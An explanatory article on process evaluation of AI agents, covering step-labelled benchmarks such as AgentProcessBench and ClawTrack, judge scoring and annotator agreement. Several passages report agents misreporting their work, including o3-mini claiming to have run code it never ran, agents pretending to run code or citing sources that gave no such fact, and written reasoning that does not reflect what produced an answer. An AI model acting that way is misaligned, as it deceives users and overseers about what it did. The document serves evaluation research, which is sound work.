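# Evaluating how AI agents reason, using annotated trajectories and verifiable evidence

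## What process evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening pages, running code, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and uses it to choose the next one. A trajectory, or trace, is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool output, and the final answer. A step is one unit of the trajectory that an evaluator can judge separately, usually one message or action by the agent.

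Most agent benchmarks use outcome evaluation, which scores a run only by its final answer or by the final state of whatever the agent was working on, such as a database. Process evaluation scores the steps the agent took to reach its result. The two often agree, but a run can pass on outcome and fail on process.

### A right answer with nothing behind it

Suppose a user asks an agent in which year the public library of Varnholt, an invented town, opened. The correct answer is 1908, and the run goes like this:

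| Step | What the agent did | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the library's opening year | Five links with short snippets, none with a year |
| 2 | Opened the town's tourism page | An address and the opening hours |
| 3 | Wrote that the town's website dates the library to 1908 | Nothing, since the agent called no tool |
| 4 | Answered "1908" | |

This run earns full marks under outcome evaluation. An annotator checking each step would pass the search and the visit to the tourism page, which was a sensible place to look, but would fail step 3 because the page text recorded in the trajectory contains no year. The annotator's verdict on a step is a step label, and the earliest step labelled wrong is the first error. The saved page is verifiable evidence, meaning recorded material that a third party can inspect to confirm or refute a claim about the run. The trajectory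 shows that the website did not give the date 1908, but it does not show where the date came from. The model may have learned it from training data or guessed it.

Real agents do much the same. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, one tool that returned search snippets and another that opened the passages behind them. They set the model to its lowest reasoning level and asked it 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, all of which needed facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent answered without opening a passage 215 times on the first dataset, 261 times on the second and 617 times on the third, and those answers were right 58.1%, 42.1% and 22.5% of the time. When Roh and Han reran the questions it had answered this way, but rejected any answer until the agent had read something, accuracy rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points. Skipping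 the evidence lowered accuracy overall, but hundreds of the runs that skipped it would still have passed an outcome check.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports a small experiment that isolates the role of luck. In 21 of 64 cases where a model needed evidence, it gave an answer that nothing it had seen supported. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. The same unsupported claim could be true or false depending on a hidden fact that changed nothing visible in the run. An outcome score marks one such run correct and the other wrong, although the agent behaved no better in the correct one.

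### What people annotate

People contribute to process evaluation in two ways. They can judge agents' runs by reading each trajectory and labelling its steps. They can also solve the task themselves and record their solution as a reference trajectory, which evaluators compare with the agents' runs.

Labels on an agent's run capture what happened in it, including mistakes that nobody foresaw, but they apply only to that run, so a new agent needs new labels. A person can record a reference solution once and use it for every later agent, but an agent may find another route that is just as good. Whether the evaluation accepts that route can depend on whether the evaluator takes checkpoints or milestones from the solution. A checkpoint is a check tied to a particular step of the reference trajectory, while a milestone is something the agent must establish, by any route, to justify its answer.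 For the Varnholt library, a checkpoint might require the agent to open the library's own history page, while a milestone would require only that some source the agent read gives the year 1908.

Trajectories are long, so evaluators often use a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade them. An agentic judge can also use tools to inspect a trajectory. Evaluators still need human labels to compare with the judge's verdicts.

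### Step labels in mathematics

Step labelling comes largely from work on mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared training a reward model on whether the final answer was right with training it on whether each step was right. A reward model scores candidate solutions so that a system can pick the best one. For the step labels, people marked each line of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which reduced the work per solution. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-problem test.

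The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than the one trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% and the other model scored 63.8%. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results there too.

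*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses step labels to test whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It stops at the first error because labels become debatable after it. If a solver finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but not help solve the problem, and annotators have no clear way to mark it. Even on this simpler task, annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics often disagreed. Three of them labeled each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three gave the same answer. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed.

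Some of the 3,400 solutions that remained reached a correct final answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two harder sets, and 51.8% for the hardest set, which contains Olympiad-level problems. Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote these solutions, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rate should still rise with difficulty for any solver, because a harder problem has more places to make a mistake and still reach the correct answer.

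Later work tried to replace human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method that has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Human labels are still useful. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench and reports very low scores for a model trained on automatically generated labels.

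### What changes when the agent uses tools

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that an annotator judging an agent with tools does not have everything they need on the page, as they would in mathematics. The agent also cannot go back and correct a mistake the way someone solving a mathematics problem can. If it has sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file, it cannot undo the action, so a later correction does not make the step harmless.

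The result of a step also depends on how the environment responds. A request for a valid web address can return an error through no fault of the agent. A customer can tell an agent something false about an order, and the agent errs if it accepts the claim without looking up the order, even if its later reasoning is sound. To judge such steps, an annotator has to see what the tools returned and what the agent could have checked.

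Exploration is also legitimate. An agent that does not know how a folder is organised has to look around, and a search that finds nothing may still have been the right thing to try. If annotators could only label steps "right" or "wrong", they would have to either reward or penalise such steps, so Fan and colleagues include a neutral label.

### The case for checking the process

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring accuracy alone is not enough when agents do critical work. If a legal brief rests on an outdated precedent, nobody can tell which part of the system introduced it without examining the run. A medical assistant may recommend a plausible treatment based on a made-up rationale, and a doctor cannot notice until the treatment does harm. A literature summary built on a misreading passes the error on to everyone who relies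 on it. In their trial runs, Gritta and colleagues saw agents take an answer from a caption without analysing the image, read only the abstract of a paper, and pretend to run code.

Their remedy is a compliance checklist, in which an expert writes the procedure an agent should follow on a task as yes-or-no questions. These might ask whether the agent used a search tool to find the race, named the right race, and used a code interpreter for the sum. A judge reads the whole trajectory and answers each question, and the compliance score is the percentage answered yes. A weighted version counts riskier omissions more heavily. The questions are as independent as possible, so an agent that goes wrong early can still earn credit for what it does properly afterwards.

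In their small feasibility study, Gritta and colleagues wrote 99 questions for 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions. Some GAIA answers have leaked onto the web, so they also created five new tasks and wrote 34 questions for them. Three OpenAI models attempted all 20 tasks, in a setup where one agent planned and another carried out the plan with tools.

| Model | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Right answers, new tasks | Right answers, GAIA |
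|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.6 | 70.2 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 44.3 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini got more answers right than GPT-4.1 mini but followed far less of the procedure. Someone choosing a model by accuracy alone would have picked o3-mini, even though it skipped or simulated steps more often.

On one of the new tasks, the model with the highest process score gave the wrong answer. The task was to identify the Formula 1 race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone, and add up the points that drivers older than 28 scored in it. GPT-4.1 found the right total and met 11 of the 12 requirements. The one it missed was to use the code interpreter for the sum, which carried a high weight, so it scored 84 rather than the 92 it would have scored with equal weights. GPT-4.1 mini scored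 97 but got the answer wrong because it made a mistake in working out which drivers to count. The third model, o3-mini, scored 25. It did not check the race calendar, chose the wrong race and reported running code that it had not run.

With only five new tasks, a single answer moves accuracy by 20 points, so the table supports little beyond the claim that accuracy and compliance differ. GPT-4.1 judged all three models, including itself, although its verdicts matched people's on 95.6% of the GAIA questions and 98.1% of the new ones. Compliance measures whether an agent followed an approved procedure, and an agent can depart from that procedure and still reason soundly. GPT-4.1 lost points for a correct sum, and some checklist questions require the agent to read one exact web address, so an agent that finds the same fact elsewhere fails them. In a hospital or a bank, however, whether the agent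 followed the procedure may be exactly what the institution needs to know.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer or act. That text may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer, so grading it may not show how the agent reasons.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this by giving multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off the written reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from what it had produced so far. One predictor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Another was a separate language model that read only the text and could decline to guess if the text did not yet indicate an answer.

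On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe could predict the answer from the model's activations almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer did not change. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same pace, which suggests that writing out the reasoning helped the model reach its answer. Changes of mind in the text were also about twice as frequent in runs without that constant high confidence. Written reasoning is thus sometimes informative, but it is hard to tell when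 from the text alone.

Agents often have to decide whether to use a tool at all. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict that decision from the activations of two small open models before either had written any reasoning. They then altered the activations to push the decision the other way. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it could not. After the intervention, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. In many of the runs where the decision flipped, the models wrote reasons for an action that the intervention had caused.

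Evaluators therefore prefer recorded actions and observations. The software that runs the agent logs each tool call as it happens, regardless of how the model describes it. Gritta and colleagues instruct their judge to check every claimed tool use against the log and to treat any missing call as one the agent never made. Roh and Han likewise label only what the saved run shows, such as an answer given after zero reads, and make no claim about what the model was thinking. Human reviewers also need to rely on the record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people reviewing a computer-using agent, six participants accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable.

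Recorded actions are also limited, because a single run cannot show whether the evidence determined the agent's answer. Zhang and Li (2026) prove this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*. Two agents can produce exactly the same trajectory on a dataset even if one would change its answer when the data changed and the other would not. A grader who sees only that run has to give both the same score. Zhang and Li also tested agents running Claude models on 18 biology questions, with the data intact, removed or altered. The agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. When a right answer counted only if the agent also reacted to the removal of the evidence and followed it when it was reversed, the figure was 41%. In one run, the gene that was the correct answer had been deleted from the data. The agent noticed it was missing, chose it anyway as the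 only option left, and received full credit. Process evaluation of a single run can establish that the agent had the evidence and described it truthfully, but only a rerun with different evidence can test whether the evidence decided the answer.

### Agreement between annotators

Step labels are judgements, and a dataset of them is worth little if another annotator would have given different ones. Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them when one label is common, since two people who mark nearly everything "sound" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

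kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 steps:

| | B: sound | B: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| A: unsound | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree that 70 of the 100 steps are "sound" and 12 are "unsound", so observed agreement is 0.82. Chance agreement is what they would reach if each kept their own share of labels but assigned them at random. Both would say "sound" with probability 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.624 and "unsound" with probability 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044, for a total of 0.668. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If annotator A had marked all 100 steps "sound", the two would still have agreed on 80 of them, but kappa would have been 0.

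The same raw agreement can yield quite different kappas. Roh and Han compared two programs that decided whether an agent had inspected enough evidence. The programs agreed on 82.1% of cases, almost the same as the invented pair, but their kappa was 0.628 because their labels were more evenly split and chance accounted for less of the agreement. Annotators can also have a high kappa and still be wrong. If two annotators accept the Varnholt agent's claim about the town's website without checking it, they will agree on step 3 and both miss the error.

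## Labelling every step in AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench, a benchmark built by Fan and colleagues, contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent steps in total, each labelled by people. It tests judges, which read a task and a complete trajectory and label each of the agent's messages. A judge's score depends on how often its labels match the human ones.

The runs cover 200 tasks, 50 each from GAIA and three other benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves customers of a business such as an airline and must follow company policy. Five models attempted every task: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

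| Source | Successful runs, of 250 | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Wrong steps, successful runs | Wrong steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 161 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 83 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL | 102 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 126 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Successful runs from every source include steps that the annotators marked wrong. Failed runs are usually longer because the agents keep trying. BFCL is the exception because it ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, which cuts many failed runs short.

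The sources also differ in where runs first go wrong. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error often occurs at the first step, when the agent writes a malformed tool call or has no workable plan for the search. On τ²-Bench, it tends to come later, when the agent has handled the opening of the conversation well but then breaks a policy or misreads a new request.

### Three labels and a rule for later steps

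A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly moves the task forward, such as calling the right tool, reading its output correctly or fixing an earlier mistake. A step gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as a plan that repeats what the agent has already said or a tool call that times out. A step gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, making up evidence, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action without changing the approach.

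Fan and colleagues gave the judges rules for some borderline cases. A false statement can get 0 if nothing later relies on it. A failed action that was worth trying once drops from 0 to −1 when the agent keeps repeating it. If the user asks for something specific and the agent does it, the step gets +1 even if it departs from the overall goal. Judges must also assess each step using only the information available at that point in the run.

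A wrong step gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a subtask that does not rely on it. Suppose an agent has to chart this year's sales but opens last year's file. Opening that file gets −1, and so do adding up the figures and drawing the chart, however well the agent does them. If the agent then notices the date and opens the right file, that step gets +1 and the penalty ends. This rule lets Fan and colleagues label the whole run, whereas ProcessBench stops at the first error.

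The rule makes labels more consistent, but the number of −1 labels can overstate the number of mistakes, because one uncorrected mistake at step 2 of a ten-step run can produce nine of them. Fan and colleagues conclude from the high share of wrong steps in failed runs that these runs fail through an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single one, but their labels cannot establish this. To find out which mistake caused a run to fail, annotators would have to mark its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

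### Annotators who saw the models' labels

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They completed a tutorial and passed a test before starting. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently, and the annotators then discussed any differences until they reached a consensus.

In pilot studies, annotators found GAIA and τ²-Bench runs tiring to label and often disagreed about them. Fan and colleagues therefore gave the annotators the official solutions, along with labels proposed by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the annotators to treat these as guidance and to verify each step themselves.

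Before discussion, the two annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. These two figures are enough to recover the chance agreement, by solving the kappa formula for it:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.891 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.53

The label counts give a similar result. Roughly 63% of steps in the dataset are labelled +1, 5% are 0 and 32% are −1, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.63² + 0.05² + 0.32² ≈ 0.50. A kappa of 0.767 is good for a task with this much room for interpretation.

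However, some of that agreement could come from the hints. If both annotators see the same suggested label for a doubtful step and accept it, they agree without having judged the step independently. This tendency to stay close to a suggestion is called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured the effect on a different task, labelling short texts. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the texts when they worked unaided and on 38% when a model's labels were already highlighted.

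Fan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that anchoring did little harm. One is that the final human labels matched those of the three hint models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators rejected many suggestions. But people can overrule a model when it is obviously wrong and still follow it when they are unsure, which is when a hint is most likely to sway them.

To test directly whether the models' labels biased the annotators, they also had a separate group relabel 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing those labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement in the main study. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels probably made the work easier without introducing much systematic bias.

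That reading is plausible, but the five-point gap could also support another. Disagreement rose by almost half, from 10.9% of steps to 15.9%. If chance agreement stayed at 0.53, kappa would fall from 0.767 to about 0.66. The comparison is also uneven, because 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals before discussion, while 84.06% is the agreement between the new labels and the final ones. If discussion removed careless mistakes, the final labels should have been easier to match than one person's first attempt, so the real drop may be larger than five points. But the new annotators were different people, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with hints.

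Two further measurements would help to separate these explanations. The first is how often annotators without hints agree with each other. If they agree only about 84% of the time, the task is harder without help, but if they agree 89% of the time, the hints probably influenced the original labels. The second is how often the old label matches the models' suggestion in cases where the old and new labels disagree. Anchoring would make these matches unusually common.

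The question matters because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied hints and were then scored as judges against the resulting labels. Any anchoring on those hints would have raised their scores, but neither model ranked first. The best judge was a Gemini model that supplied no hints. Anchoring could also have raised the scores of other models that make the same mistakes as these two. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that a test using human labels as its standard cannot detect errors that the people and the model share.

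Showing annotators the model's answer only after they record their own would avoid much of the problem. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text in several languages, makes this simple change to the procedure. Annotators can still use the model's answer to catch something they missed, and the researchers keep a record of what each person thought beforehand.

### Two ways to score a judge

Fan and colleagues score judges by step accuracy and first-error accuracy:

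step accuracy = steps on which the judge's label matches the human label / all steps

first-error accuracy = trajectories on which the judge and the humans place the first −1 at the same step / all trajectories

Step accuracy pools the steps of all trajectories, so a 20-step trajectory counts ten times as much as a two-step one. First-error accuracy gives each trajectory the same weight. It also counts the judge as correct on a trajectory if neither the judge nor the humans marked any step −1.

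Here is how both work on an invented run of six steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Judge's label | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Match | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The labels match on four of six steps, so step accuracy is 66.7%. The humans place the first error at step 3 and the judge places it at step 4, so the judge scores zero for locating the first error. It would also have scored zero if it had found no error. The judge marked an error only after the agent had started building on the mistake, a natural failure when errors carry forward.

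The two measures can rank judges in opposite orders. In one τ²-Bench run that Fan and colleagues describe, a customer with a delayed flight from Phoenix to Seattle said she was a Gold member and asked for compensation. In its fourth message, the agent offered her a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" without checking her status. It then looked up her account, found that she was a regular member, and told her so. When she kept asking for more than the policy allowed, it transferred her to a human agent.

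The annotators gave the fourth message −1 and the other seven +1. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave all eight +1, so it matched seven of the eight labels but missed the only error. GPT-5.2 caught the error but also gave −1 to the last three messages, so it matched only five. Gemini therefore scores higher on step accuracy, and GPT-5.2 scores higher on first-error accuracy. GPT-5.2's labels would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a judge can catch an agent's mistakes, even though it was too strict after the error.

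The same run also shows a weakness of the propagation rule, which covers how to label steps that depend on a mistake but leaves someone to judge when the agent has corrected it. GPT-5.2 objected that, even after finding the mismatch, the agent still quoted the $50 as available without confirming that the customer qualified. The annotators evidently thought the agent had done enough to recover.

### How well the judges did

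Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges. They counted a model as two separate judges if they tested it both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows some of the 20.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
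| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Even the best judge failed to locate the first error, or wrongly reported one, in about a third of trajectories. Thinking raised Gemini's score for finding the first error by 10.8 points, but its score for labelling steps in general by only 3.3. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are a better guide to the task's difficulty than to current judges' abilities.

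A step accuracy of 60% or 70% is close to what a judge would get by giving every step +1, since about 63% of all steps are +1. Eight of the 20 judges scored below 63%, all of them open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. On BFCL, where agents made fewer wrong steps, giving every step +1 would score roughly 77%, and only Gemini and Kimi with thinking clearly beat that. Chance-corrected scores such as kappa would account for the high share of +1 steps, but Fan and colleagues report kappa only for the human annotators.

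Fan and colleagues examined two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking, and found that both gave too many steps a +1 label, Qwen3 more often. They missed small factual errors in long messages, subtly wrong tool calls, and repeats of actions that had already failed. They sometimes made the opposite mistake, marking a sound step as a violation of a constraint that the task did not contain.

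Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the neutral label itself. Whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found, and a judge that follows the rule against hindsight cannot take that into account. There is also no sharp line between reasonable exploration (0), a wasteful repeat (−1) and a thorough search that the task requires (+1).

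However, neutral steps account for little of the judges' lost accuracy. They make up only about 5% of the dataset, so a judge that mislabelled all of them and nothing else would still score about 95%. Most of the 18 points the best judge lost must come from confusing sound steps with wrong ones.

Longer trajectories were harder to judge. On the longest quarter of trajectories from each source, the judges' step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and their first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

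Some failures also have no obvious step to label. For example, an agent may take only sensible actions but never check a customer's identity. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason why its training method worked less well on AgentProcessBench than on mathematics. The method rewards a judge only for a correct verdict on the whole run, in the hope that it will learn to check the steps. It raised the first-error accuracy of three small Qwen3 models by 2.5 to 5.4 points. A judge can rarely tell whether a mathematical answer is right without checking the derivation, but it may be able to tell that an agent's run failed from what is missing, without learning to find a wrong step.

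Training directly on the human labels had a larger effect. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the trajectories, rewarding it for step accuracy, and its score on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Its starting score was below the 63% it would have got by labelling every step as sound, so part of the gain may have come from learning how common each label is.

### Why agents that stop early look good

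The step labels can also describe the agents, but the share of steps labelled +1 is a poor way to rank them. The smallest agent, Qwen3 4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before making more wrong steps.

Suppose two agents make the same mistake at step 3, after two sound steps. One stops there, so two of its three steps are sound, or 67%. The other continues to step 10 without noticing the mistake, which makes every later step unsound too, so only two of its ten steps are sound, or 20%. Measured by the share of sound steps, the first agent appears to reason about three times as well as the second, although both went wrong at the same point and neither completed the task.

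Fan and colleagues present first-error accuracy as the fairer measure because the length of a run does not affect it. This solves the problem for judges, since a judge cannot gain or lose many points from one long cascade of errors. It does not score the agents themselves, but an evaluator could compare them by reporting how often each agent completes a run without any step labelled −1, alongside how often it completes the task.

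### Choosing among eight runs

An agent can attempt a task several times and submit only its best run, if something can tell which one that is. Fan and colleagues tested whether step labels help with this choice on GAIA, using eight runs per task and five judges. They compared four rules:

- choose the first run that the judge considers successful (outcome only)
- choose the run with the most +1 steps
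- choose the run with the highest share of +1 steps
- keep the runs that the judge considers successful, and use the step labels to choose among them (two-stage)

| Judge | Outcome only | Two-stage | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
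| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Fan and colleagues call these five models generators in this test and step evaluators in a later one that repeats some of the same figures. They report one majority-voting score and one upper limit for all five, which suggests that every model judged the same set of runs. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer and needs no judge, scored 49.1%. The upper limit, which a perfect selector would reach, was 77.4%.

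The two-stage rule beat the outcome-only rule for all five judges, and Fan and colleagues conclude that step labels add useful information. The gains are small enough to call for caution. Fan and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/53. According to *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), the easiest of the three levels in GAIA's validation set has 53 tasks, so they probably used those. If so, the two-stage rule gained three tasks with Qwen3, eight with Qwen3 thinking, one with DeepSeek, four with DeepSeek thinking and one with Gemini.

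Two of the five gains would then be one task each. A score near 55% on 53 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, or between three and four tasks. Comparing rules on the same runs removes some of that noise, and gains for all five judges are some evidence of a real improvement, but only the eight-task gain is large. The judge with that gain had the lowest outcome-only score in the table and ended one task above majority voting.

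Fan and colleagues used the same selection test to check the propagation rule. They had three judges label each step on its own, without carrying errors forward, and applied the two-stage rule again.

| Judge | Errors carry forward | Each step on its own | Change in tasks, if there were 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% | −3 |

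They infer that propagating errors to later steps helps when the judge can recognise which of those steps depend on a mistake. The result for DeepSeek with thinking supports this. Without propagation, its step labels made selection worse, since the two-stage rule succeeded on three fewer tasks than the judge's outcome verdict alone. The changes for the other two judges are small enough to be noise. The experiment also tests the labels only for selecting successful runs. Lowering the score of every run that contains an uncorrected mistake naturally helps with that, but it need not give the best account of which steps were reasonable.

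### Scoring each turn on a scale in ClawTrack

Three labels cannot distinguish a brilliant step from an adequate one, or a wasteful step from a careless one. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, use graded scores instead. Their benchmark has 320 tasks in eight areas, including finance, law, travel and software operations. The agents work with simulated services such as email and calendars, which return the same data in every run. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn from 0 to 1 on four dimensions:

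- goal alignment (g): whether the turn pursues something the task needs
- efficiency (e): whether it avoids wasted work
- information use (i): whether it draws on what the agent has already found
- result verification (v): whether the agent checks its results

The score for a turn combines them as follows:

turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

Goal alignment multiplies the rest of a turn's score, so an efficient turn that pursues the wrong goal scores little or nothing. A run's process score is the average of its turn scores.

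Each task has its own rubric, which describes what earns a score in each of five bands. In one task, the agent has to reconcile sales records from three files. Reading all three files in one turn earns a top score for efficiency, while reading a file line by line with separate calls earns a bottom score. For verification, the agent must make a concrete check, such as confirming that the totals in its summary match the detailed table. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, then Claude Opus 4.8 generated the rest from those examples and people reviewed the results. The rubrics contain 12,541 items in total.

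In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a fish bag described in it.

| Turn | What the agent did | g | e | i | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the paper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2 | Opened a relevant page, found part of the information | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
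| 4 | Opened the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared it with other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6 | Gave the correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

For turn 3, the formula gives 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. The average over six turns is 0.662, and without the detour it would have been about 0.78. The score recovers as soon as the agent returns to the task. ClawTrack has no rule that carries an error forward, so later turns lose points only for faults the judge finds in them.

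To pass a trial in ClawTrack, an agent needs a process score of at least 0.60 and an outcome score of at least 0.75. Wu and colleagues ran 21 models through more than 16,000 trials and found that process and outcome were only moderately correlated, at 0.466. Their main result is the rate of what they call lucky passes, which meet the outcome threshold but not the process one. The rate was 21.2%, apparently as a share of the trials that passed on outcome. In one lucky pass, the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches and got a perfect outcome score but a process score of 0.38.

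"Lucky" here covers more than guessing. Efficiency has 40% of the weight inside the brackets, so an agent can fail on process because it took a long route to a well-supported answer. Fan and colleagues' scheme would label many reasonable but fruitless searches 0, without changing the labels of the surrounding steps. ClawTrack's score is useful to someone paying for every tool call, but a low score alone does not show that the evidence behind an answer was weak.

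Wu and colleagues also report that models in general were weakest at result verification, and that their scores on it changed little between easy and hard tasks. The scoring may contribute to both findings. In the fish-bag run, the first five turns each have a verification score of 0.5, which Wu and colleagues describe as the default for turns before the last. If the judge applies that default widely, the average verification score for a long run will stay near 0.5 whether the task is easy or hard.

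The human check on ClawTrack is much smaller than the one on AgentProcessBench. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks on all four dimensions, with a kappa of 0.874. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.912 and a kappa of 0.851 with the experts' averaged scores. Wu and colleagues also report 0.874 as the agreement between the experts who wrote the rubrics, which is a different task, so it is unclear whether both figures are right. In either case, the high agreement shows that people given a detailed rubric read it the same way, but leaves open whether other experts would have written the same rubric.

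Wu and colleagues tested whether the process scores are useful for choosing training data. They trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful runs picked at random, and trained copies of the same models on the 5,000 successful runs with the highest process scores. The models trained on the high-scoring runs did better on process, which is expected because the same judge selected the data and scored the results. Their average outcome scores were also higher, by 0.084 to 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the process scores reflect more than the judge's preferences.

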